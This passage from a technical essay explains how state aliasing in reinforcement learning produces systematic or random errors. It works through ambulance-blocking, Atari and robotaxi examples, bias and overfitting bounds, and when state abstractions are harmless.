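Leaving the legs out of the simulator did Spot little harm, but an agent trained without ambulances blocks every one it meets. One formula covers both outcomes. Write p(a | z) for the probability that the agent takes action a in the merged state z. As before, A(s, a) is 1 if that action is unacceptable in the real state s, and 0 otherwise. The chance of an error in s is:

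e(s) = Σ_a p(a | z) A(s, a)

The agent uses the same action probabilities in every real state behind z, but A differs between those states. If e(s) is 0 in all of them, the merge causes no errors in z. If e(s) is 1 in one of them, the agent makes an error every time that state occurs. If e(s) is between 0 and 1, errors in that state occur at random. If an agent always takes the same action in z, e(s) can only be 0 or 1, so its errors always repeat. For an agent with memory, z includes what it remembers.

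### Two meanings of "systematic"

An error with e(s) = 1 is systematic in the sense that it recurs whenever the real situation does. People also call an error systematic when they can predict it from something the agent observes. That depends on the error rate of the merged state:

E(z) = Σ_s d(s | z) e(s)

Here d(s | z) is the share of visits to z after deployment in which the real state is s. Visible features help predict errors only if E(z) differs across merged states.

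Two invented towns show that an error can recur without being predictable. In both, 1% of large vehicles are ambulances and 10% are white. The car can see colour, and it always continues unless it asks a supervisor for help. In one town every ambulance is white, while in the other ambulances come in the same mix of colours as other large vehicles. As in the motorway example, the penalty is 100 for blocking an ambulance, 2 for asking a supervisor and 1 for pulling over for an ambulance.

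| Per 1,000 large vehicles | All ambulances white | Ambulances in any colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances among the 100 white vehicles | 10 | 1 |
| Ambulances among the other 900 | 0 | 9 |
| Penalty if the car never asks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty if it asks about white vehicles | 210 | 1,101 |
| Penalty if it asks about all of them | 2,010 | 2,010 |

Without help, the car blocks every ambulance in both towns. In the town where all ambulances are white, asking about white vehicles removes almost four fifths of the penalty. In the town where colour doesn't help identify ambulances, the best policy is never to ask, because asking is worthwhile only if more than about 2 per cent of the vehicles the car asks about are ambulances.

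Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumed in 2018 that blind spots "do not occur at random" and correlate with features the agent knows, such as a vehicle's size or colour. Such a correlation can exist without being very useful. In the town with ambulances of any colour, every state with a large vehicle behind the car is a blind spot by their definition, so size predicts blind spots very well but doesn't show which large vehicles are ambulances. Catcher can't be used to test the assumption, because its designers built the correlation in. The assumption probably holds to some degree on real roads, because ambulances are more common near hospitals, but the 2018 experiments don't show how far it holds there.

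Errors can also occur at a predictable rate without recurring every time. When the imitator at the four doors samples its action, e(s) is ⅔ whichever door is safe. An observer can predict that it will fail two times in three, but not whether it will fail on a particular attempt.

### What more data can remove

A repeated error doesn't prove that states have been merged, because an agent with too little training can also make the same mistake every time and stop after more training. In *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017) separate the two possibilities for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They split lost performance into asymptotic bias, which remains even with unlimited data, and overfitting, the additional loss from limited data.

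The bias depends on how much the agent's summary of its history reveals about the hidden state. A belief state lists the probability of each hidden state, given what the agent knows. Take the belief based on the summary and the belief based on the full history, and add up the differences between their probabilities. If the total is never more than ε, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the bias is at most:

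2ε R_max / (1 − γ)³

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.02 R_max / 0.001 = 20 R_max. But no policy can earn more than R_max / (1 − γ) = 10 R_max, so the bound rules nothing out. It is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)² / 2, which is 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and 0.00005 for γ = 0.99.

The corresponding bound on overfitting is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data and grows with the number of summaries the agent must distinguish. Suppose there are five observations, two actions and 10,000 examples of each action for each summary. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.3 R_max for an agent that uses only the current observation. Also using the previous observation and action raises the number of summaries from 5 to 50 and the bound to about 9.3 R_max. François-Lavet and colleagues call both bounds loose.

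Their experiments are more useful than the bounds. On 50 randomly generated POMDPs, short histories worked best when there were few recorded runs, and longer ones became better as the number grew. The same happened in a simulated home energy system that used real solar data from a Belgian household. The agent couldn't observe the time of day, season or weather, but past production and consumption gave clues to them. An agent with little data may therefore do better if it ignores a real distinction between states.

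Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, use a simplified model of neural networks that share components to calculate when pooling data from different situations improves estimates. In the simplest case, two situations have true values that differ by d, and the learner has n samples of each, with noise of variance σ². One pooled estimate is more accurate on average than two separate ones if d² < 2σ²/n. With d = 1 and σ = 5, pooling is better below 50 samples per situation and worse above. More accurate estimates can still produce a less accurate final output. In another of their examples, pooling three estimates lowers their average squared error from 1 to ⅚ but raises the final output's from 6 to 9.

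The split into bias and overfitting leaves out most of the loss in the ambulance example, because it compares the agent with the best policy that uses only the observed history. Suppose that 1.1 per cent of large vehicles are ambulances, both in training and on the road, and that nothing in the history reveals them. With the quiet-road penalties, the best such policy is to pull over every time, for a penalty of 1 per encounter. An agent with unlimited data would learn that policy, so the bias is zero. An agent with 1,000 training encounters has about a 34 per cent chance of meeting fewer than ten ambulances. If it does, it learns to continue, and its average penalty is 1.1. Overfitting therefore adds about 0.034 per encounter. With 100,000 training encounters, the chance of learning the wrong action falls to about 0.1 per cent. A driver who could see which vehicles were ambulances would have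 an average penalty of 0.011, and the difference of 0.989 between that and the best history-based policy counts as neither bias nor overfitting.

The split also assumes that the data come from the world where the agent will act. An agent trained on unlimited data from a simulator without ambulances learns the best policy for that simulator, and both terms are zero there.

Bias can be large even when the agent's description allows a perfect policy. Moving right is best everywhere in the corridor, but the one-step learner would turn back even with unlimited data. A later theorem by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan extends their averaging result to other ways of grouping states. Under certain conditions on how the agent's experience settles down, Q-learning converges to the solution of a decision problem built from long-run average probabilities and rewards. Convergence doesn't show that an agent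 performs well. Gözel cites a 2002 example by Perkins and Pendrith in which an agent that never converged did better than one that did.

### Noise and missing information

A detector that misses an ambulance in 10 per cent of frames, independently each time, will miss it in all five frames of a five-frame sequence once in 100,000 sequences. A detector that lacks the feature needed to detect the ambulance will miss it in all five frames every time.

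Real detectors may combine the two faults. Suppose another detector never recognises the 1 per cent of ambulances with unusual paint and misses the others in 10 per cent of frames, at random. Its overall miss rate is 10.9 per cent, barely higher than the 10 per cent of the detector with only independent errors. But it misses five frames in a row for about 1 per cent of ambulances, a thousand times as often as that detector. An engineer would see this difference at once by grouping the frames by vehicle, but could easily overlook it by measuring only the miss rate per frame.

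The agent's training error can also give a clue. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) shows that hidden variables can leave an error that better fitting can't remove, because the correct value varies while the visible input stays the same. If 10 per cent of the training encounters involve an ambulance, the best single prediction for continuing is −10, and its root-mean-square error is 30. If none do, the minimum error is 0, so the training error gives no clue.

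Pure chance can produce the same minimum error. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of modified Atari games, use a standard formula to separate chance from aliasing. They apply it to the next state, but it works equally well for a reward r:

Var(r | z, a) = mean over s of Var(r | s, a) + variance over s of Mean(r | s, a)

The mean on the right measures the chance variation that would remain if the agent knew the real state, and the other term measures the variation caused by merging. If 10 per cent of encounters involve an ambulance, the total variance is 900, all of it from merging, because the penalty is always 100 with an ambulance and 0 without one. If random debris caused a penalty of 100 in one encounter out of ten, the variance would also be 900, but all of it would come from chance. The agent's records could look the same in both cases, so only someone who knew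 the real state in each encounter could calculate the two terms.

A more direct test is to supply the missing information and see whether the errors stop, as Zhu and Chang did with hotel B's inventory. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports a similar test on language-model agents that, at some steps, needed an earlier result they could no longer access. Their accuracy on those steps was 11.3 per cent. It rose to 100 per cent when the researchers supplied the result and fell to 0 when they supplied an irrelevant value of the same length.

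When the task was to keep a running sum, the first error coincided with the first missing input in all 27 trials. The match was weaker when the task was to track the largest number so far, because a missing number often wasn't the largest. Errors also spread to steps where nothing was missing. One agent made 19 errors at steps with missing inputs and 26 at later steps where it correctly added a number to a wrong total. As in the corridor, an error may appear somewhere other than where the information was lost.

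An observer can also mistake noise for a missing feature. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* tried to infer an agent's blind spots from its actions when 30 per cent of its behaviour was noise. A model that did not account for noise inferred extra blind spots from the random actions. Accounting for noise made the estimates more accurate, although the amount of noise was harder to infer than the blind spots.

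### Merges that do no harm

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted state abstractions (rules for merging states) into five classes. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the guarantees for each class. The table orders the classes from the strictest condition to the loosest. "Planning" means calculating the best policy from a known model of the merged states.

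| What the merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Q-values of every action under every policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Q-values of every action under the best policy | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy |
| Best action and its value | Finds the best policy | Finds the best policy, though its values may not settle if exploration changes |
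| Best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The merged places in the corridor share only their best action. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an even simpler example of how this can mislead a learner. The agent first chooses either a reward of 0 and a move to state A, or a reward of 1 and a move to state B. It then chooses between two actions. In A, both give a reward of 3. In B, one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The action that gives 1 in B is therefore a best action in both states.

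An agent that distinguishes A from B compares 0 + 3 for moving to A with 1 + 1 for moving to B, and moves to A. If it merges them, it learns a single value v for both, compares 0 + v with 1 + v, and moves to B, so it gets 2 instead of 3. This happens for any value of v, so changing the training weights would not help. Averaging the complete returns from each move would help, because the agent would then compare totals of 3 and 2.

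Jong and Stone's remedy is to ignore a feature only during certain stretches of a task. In their taxi example, the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the car. The agent learns a routine for the stretch before pickup that ignores the destination, but it uses the full state to decide when to run the routine. If ignoring the feature causes trouble somewhere, the agent can learn not to use the routine there. This remedy can't help with a feature that the simulator lacks, because the full state must include the feature.

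Whether a merge is harmless also depends on the environment. In a simulator without ambulances, the hidden variable has the same value in every state, so ignoring ambulances meets the strictest condition in the table. Ignoring them on the road fails even the loosest condition. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of tasks and keeping every feature that matters in at least one of them. They acknowledge that the selected features may be insufficient for a new task if the sample is small or the task is rare.

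Exact matches are uncommon, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) considers states that are only nearly alike. If the best-policy Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, those values differ by as much as 1219, so the bound is 243,800, far above the highest possible value of 5000. To guarantee a loss of no more than 250, the values would have to agree to within 1.25. Merges with larger differences may still be harmless, but the theorem can't show it.

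Barsainyan and colleagues found a merge of this kind in the game Boxing. The learning program DreamerV3 scored 86.9 with the score and clock hidden and 84.2 with both visible. With only three training runs per condition, the difference is too small to count as an improvement, but hiding them did no apparent harm. The clock affects how much reward is left to win, though probably not which move is best, so this merge may well belong to the class in which Q-learning can fail. When the researchers hid most of the right half of the screen, the agents learned to keep their opponents in the visible part, which shows that an agent can sometimes avoid the situations it would confuse.

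### Relevant to safety but not to reward

The conditions in the table define harm in terms of reward. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of an agent's actions, points out that a feature can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety. Suppose a delivery van's reward depends only on its arrival time, and two streets are equally fast, but children are playing in one of them. A near miss wouldn't delay the van, so merging the two streets could meet even the strictest condition in the table, although one street is much more dangerous to drive through.

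The same problem could arise in a simulator with ambulances. If the reward measures only the car's own progress, the agent loses 1 point for pulling over and none for continuing, whether or not an ambulance is waiting. The agent would learn to continue even if it could identify every ambulance. McCallum's method, which adds a distinction only when it helps to predict future reward, would leave the two situations merged. The designers would also have to penalise blocking the ambulance, or measure safety separately from reward.

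The argument is sound in principle, but there is little direct evidence of how often it matters. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which visual distractions lowered agents' scores, but acknowledge that these don't show which internal features represent physical hazards. Huang makes the related point about statistical tests that a description can have the Markov property or predict well without keeping the distinctions a particular task's decisions require. An engineer who cares about safety must therefore include it in the task definition before testing whether a description is adequate.

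### Where the missing information is

Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish aliasing that better feature extraction can resolve from aliasing that it can't. An ordinary Atari screen contains the information an agent needs to play, but the agent has to learn to extract it from the pixels. If part of the screen is hidden, even a more powerful network can't recover it from the current image.

Better processing could in principle have found the pedestrian's legs in the Cruise car's camera images. Gigapixel's plain boxes leave out a school bus's stop arm, so no processing can recover it. Even when the information is in the image, training must give the agent a reason to use it, and a simulator without ambulances gives it no reason to use flashing lights. The survey by Wang and colleagues adds a third cause of aliasing, a failure to use history correctly.

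### The cases compared

If some action is acceptable in all the merged states, such as pulling over on a quiet road, the agent could avoid errors by taking it, but may not learn to. If no action is acceptable in all of them, an agent that can't tell the states apart will make errors in at least one. Whether those errors are systematic or random depends on how the agent chooses its action.

In the table, "trace in history" means earlier observations or actions that could separate the merged states. "Visible correlates" means current features that could help predict the error. The entries for the two robotaxi crashes are the least certain, because the companies' reports don't describe how the software was trained.

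| Case | Shared acceptable action | Training weight | Action rule | Trace in history | Visible correlates | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Pulling over, if needless stops are tolerable | Zero for ambulances | Highest value | Perhaps, from traffic behind | Perhaps size and colour | Repeats with every ambulance |
| Catcher | None under the strict oracle | Zero for bad fruit | Highest value | None | Side of the screen | Repeats with bad fruit, only on the right half |
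| FlappyBird | Probably flying low | Zero for copper pipes | Highest value | None described | Height of the pipe | Repeats at low copper pipes |
| Corridor | Moving right | Changes with the agent's behaviour | Highest value, from one-step learning | Previous place | State 3 | Turning back in state 3, which comes and goes during learning |
| Two opposite states | None | Depends on exploration | Highest value | Last action | None | Repeats on every step, except perhaps the first |
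| Two opposite states | None | Depends on exploration | Coin toss | Last action | None | Scattered over half the steps |
| NAO | Perhaps slowing down | Zero for "unsteady" | Learned policy | Recent velocities | None in the four numbers | Likely to recur after sharp turns, with added noise |
| Spot | Usually the same command | Effects of posture not simulated | Learned policy | Not needed | Not needed | Little or none |
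| Four doors | Door 1, if a reward of 1 is enough | One third for each safe door | Sampling | None | None | Scattered over two thirds of episodes |
| Four doors | Door 1, if a reward of 1 is enough | One third for each safe door | Most likely action | None | None | Repeats whenever a different door is safe |
| Hotels | None, if the price must match exactly | Share of visits with each inventory | Sampling | Partial, in hotel B's last prices | Partial, in the state of the market | Scattered |
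| Hotels | None, if the price must match exactly | Share of visits with each inventory | Most likely price | Partial, in hotel B's last prices | Partial, in the state of the market | Repeats for the less common inventories |
| Towed pickup | Perhaps keeping clear of the pickup | Unknown | Unknown | Its persistent position | Its angle | Two cars made the same error |
| Pedestrian under the car | Waiting for a remote worker | Unknown | Choice based on the type of collision | 36 seconds of tracking | Legs in one camera's image | Seen once, so recurrence is unknown |
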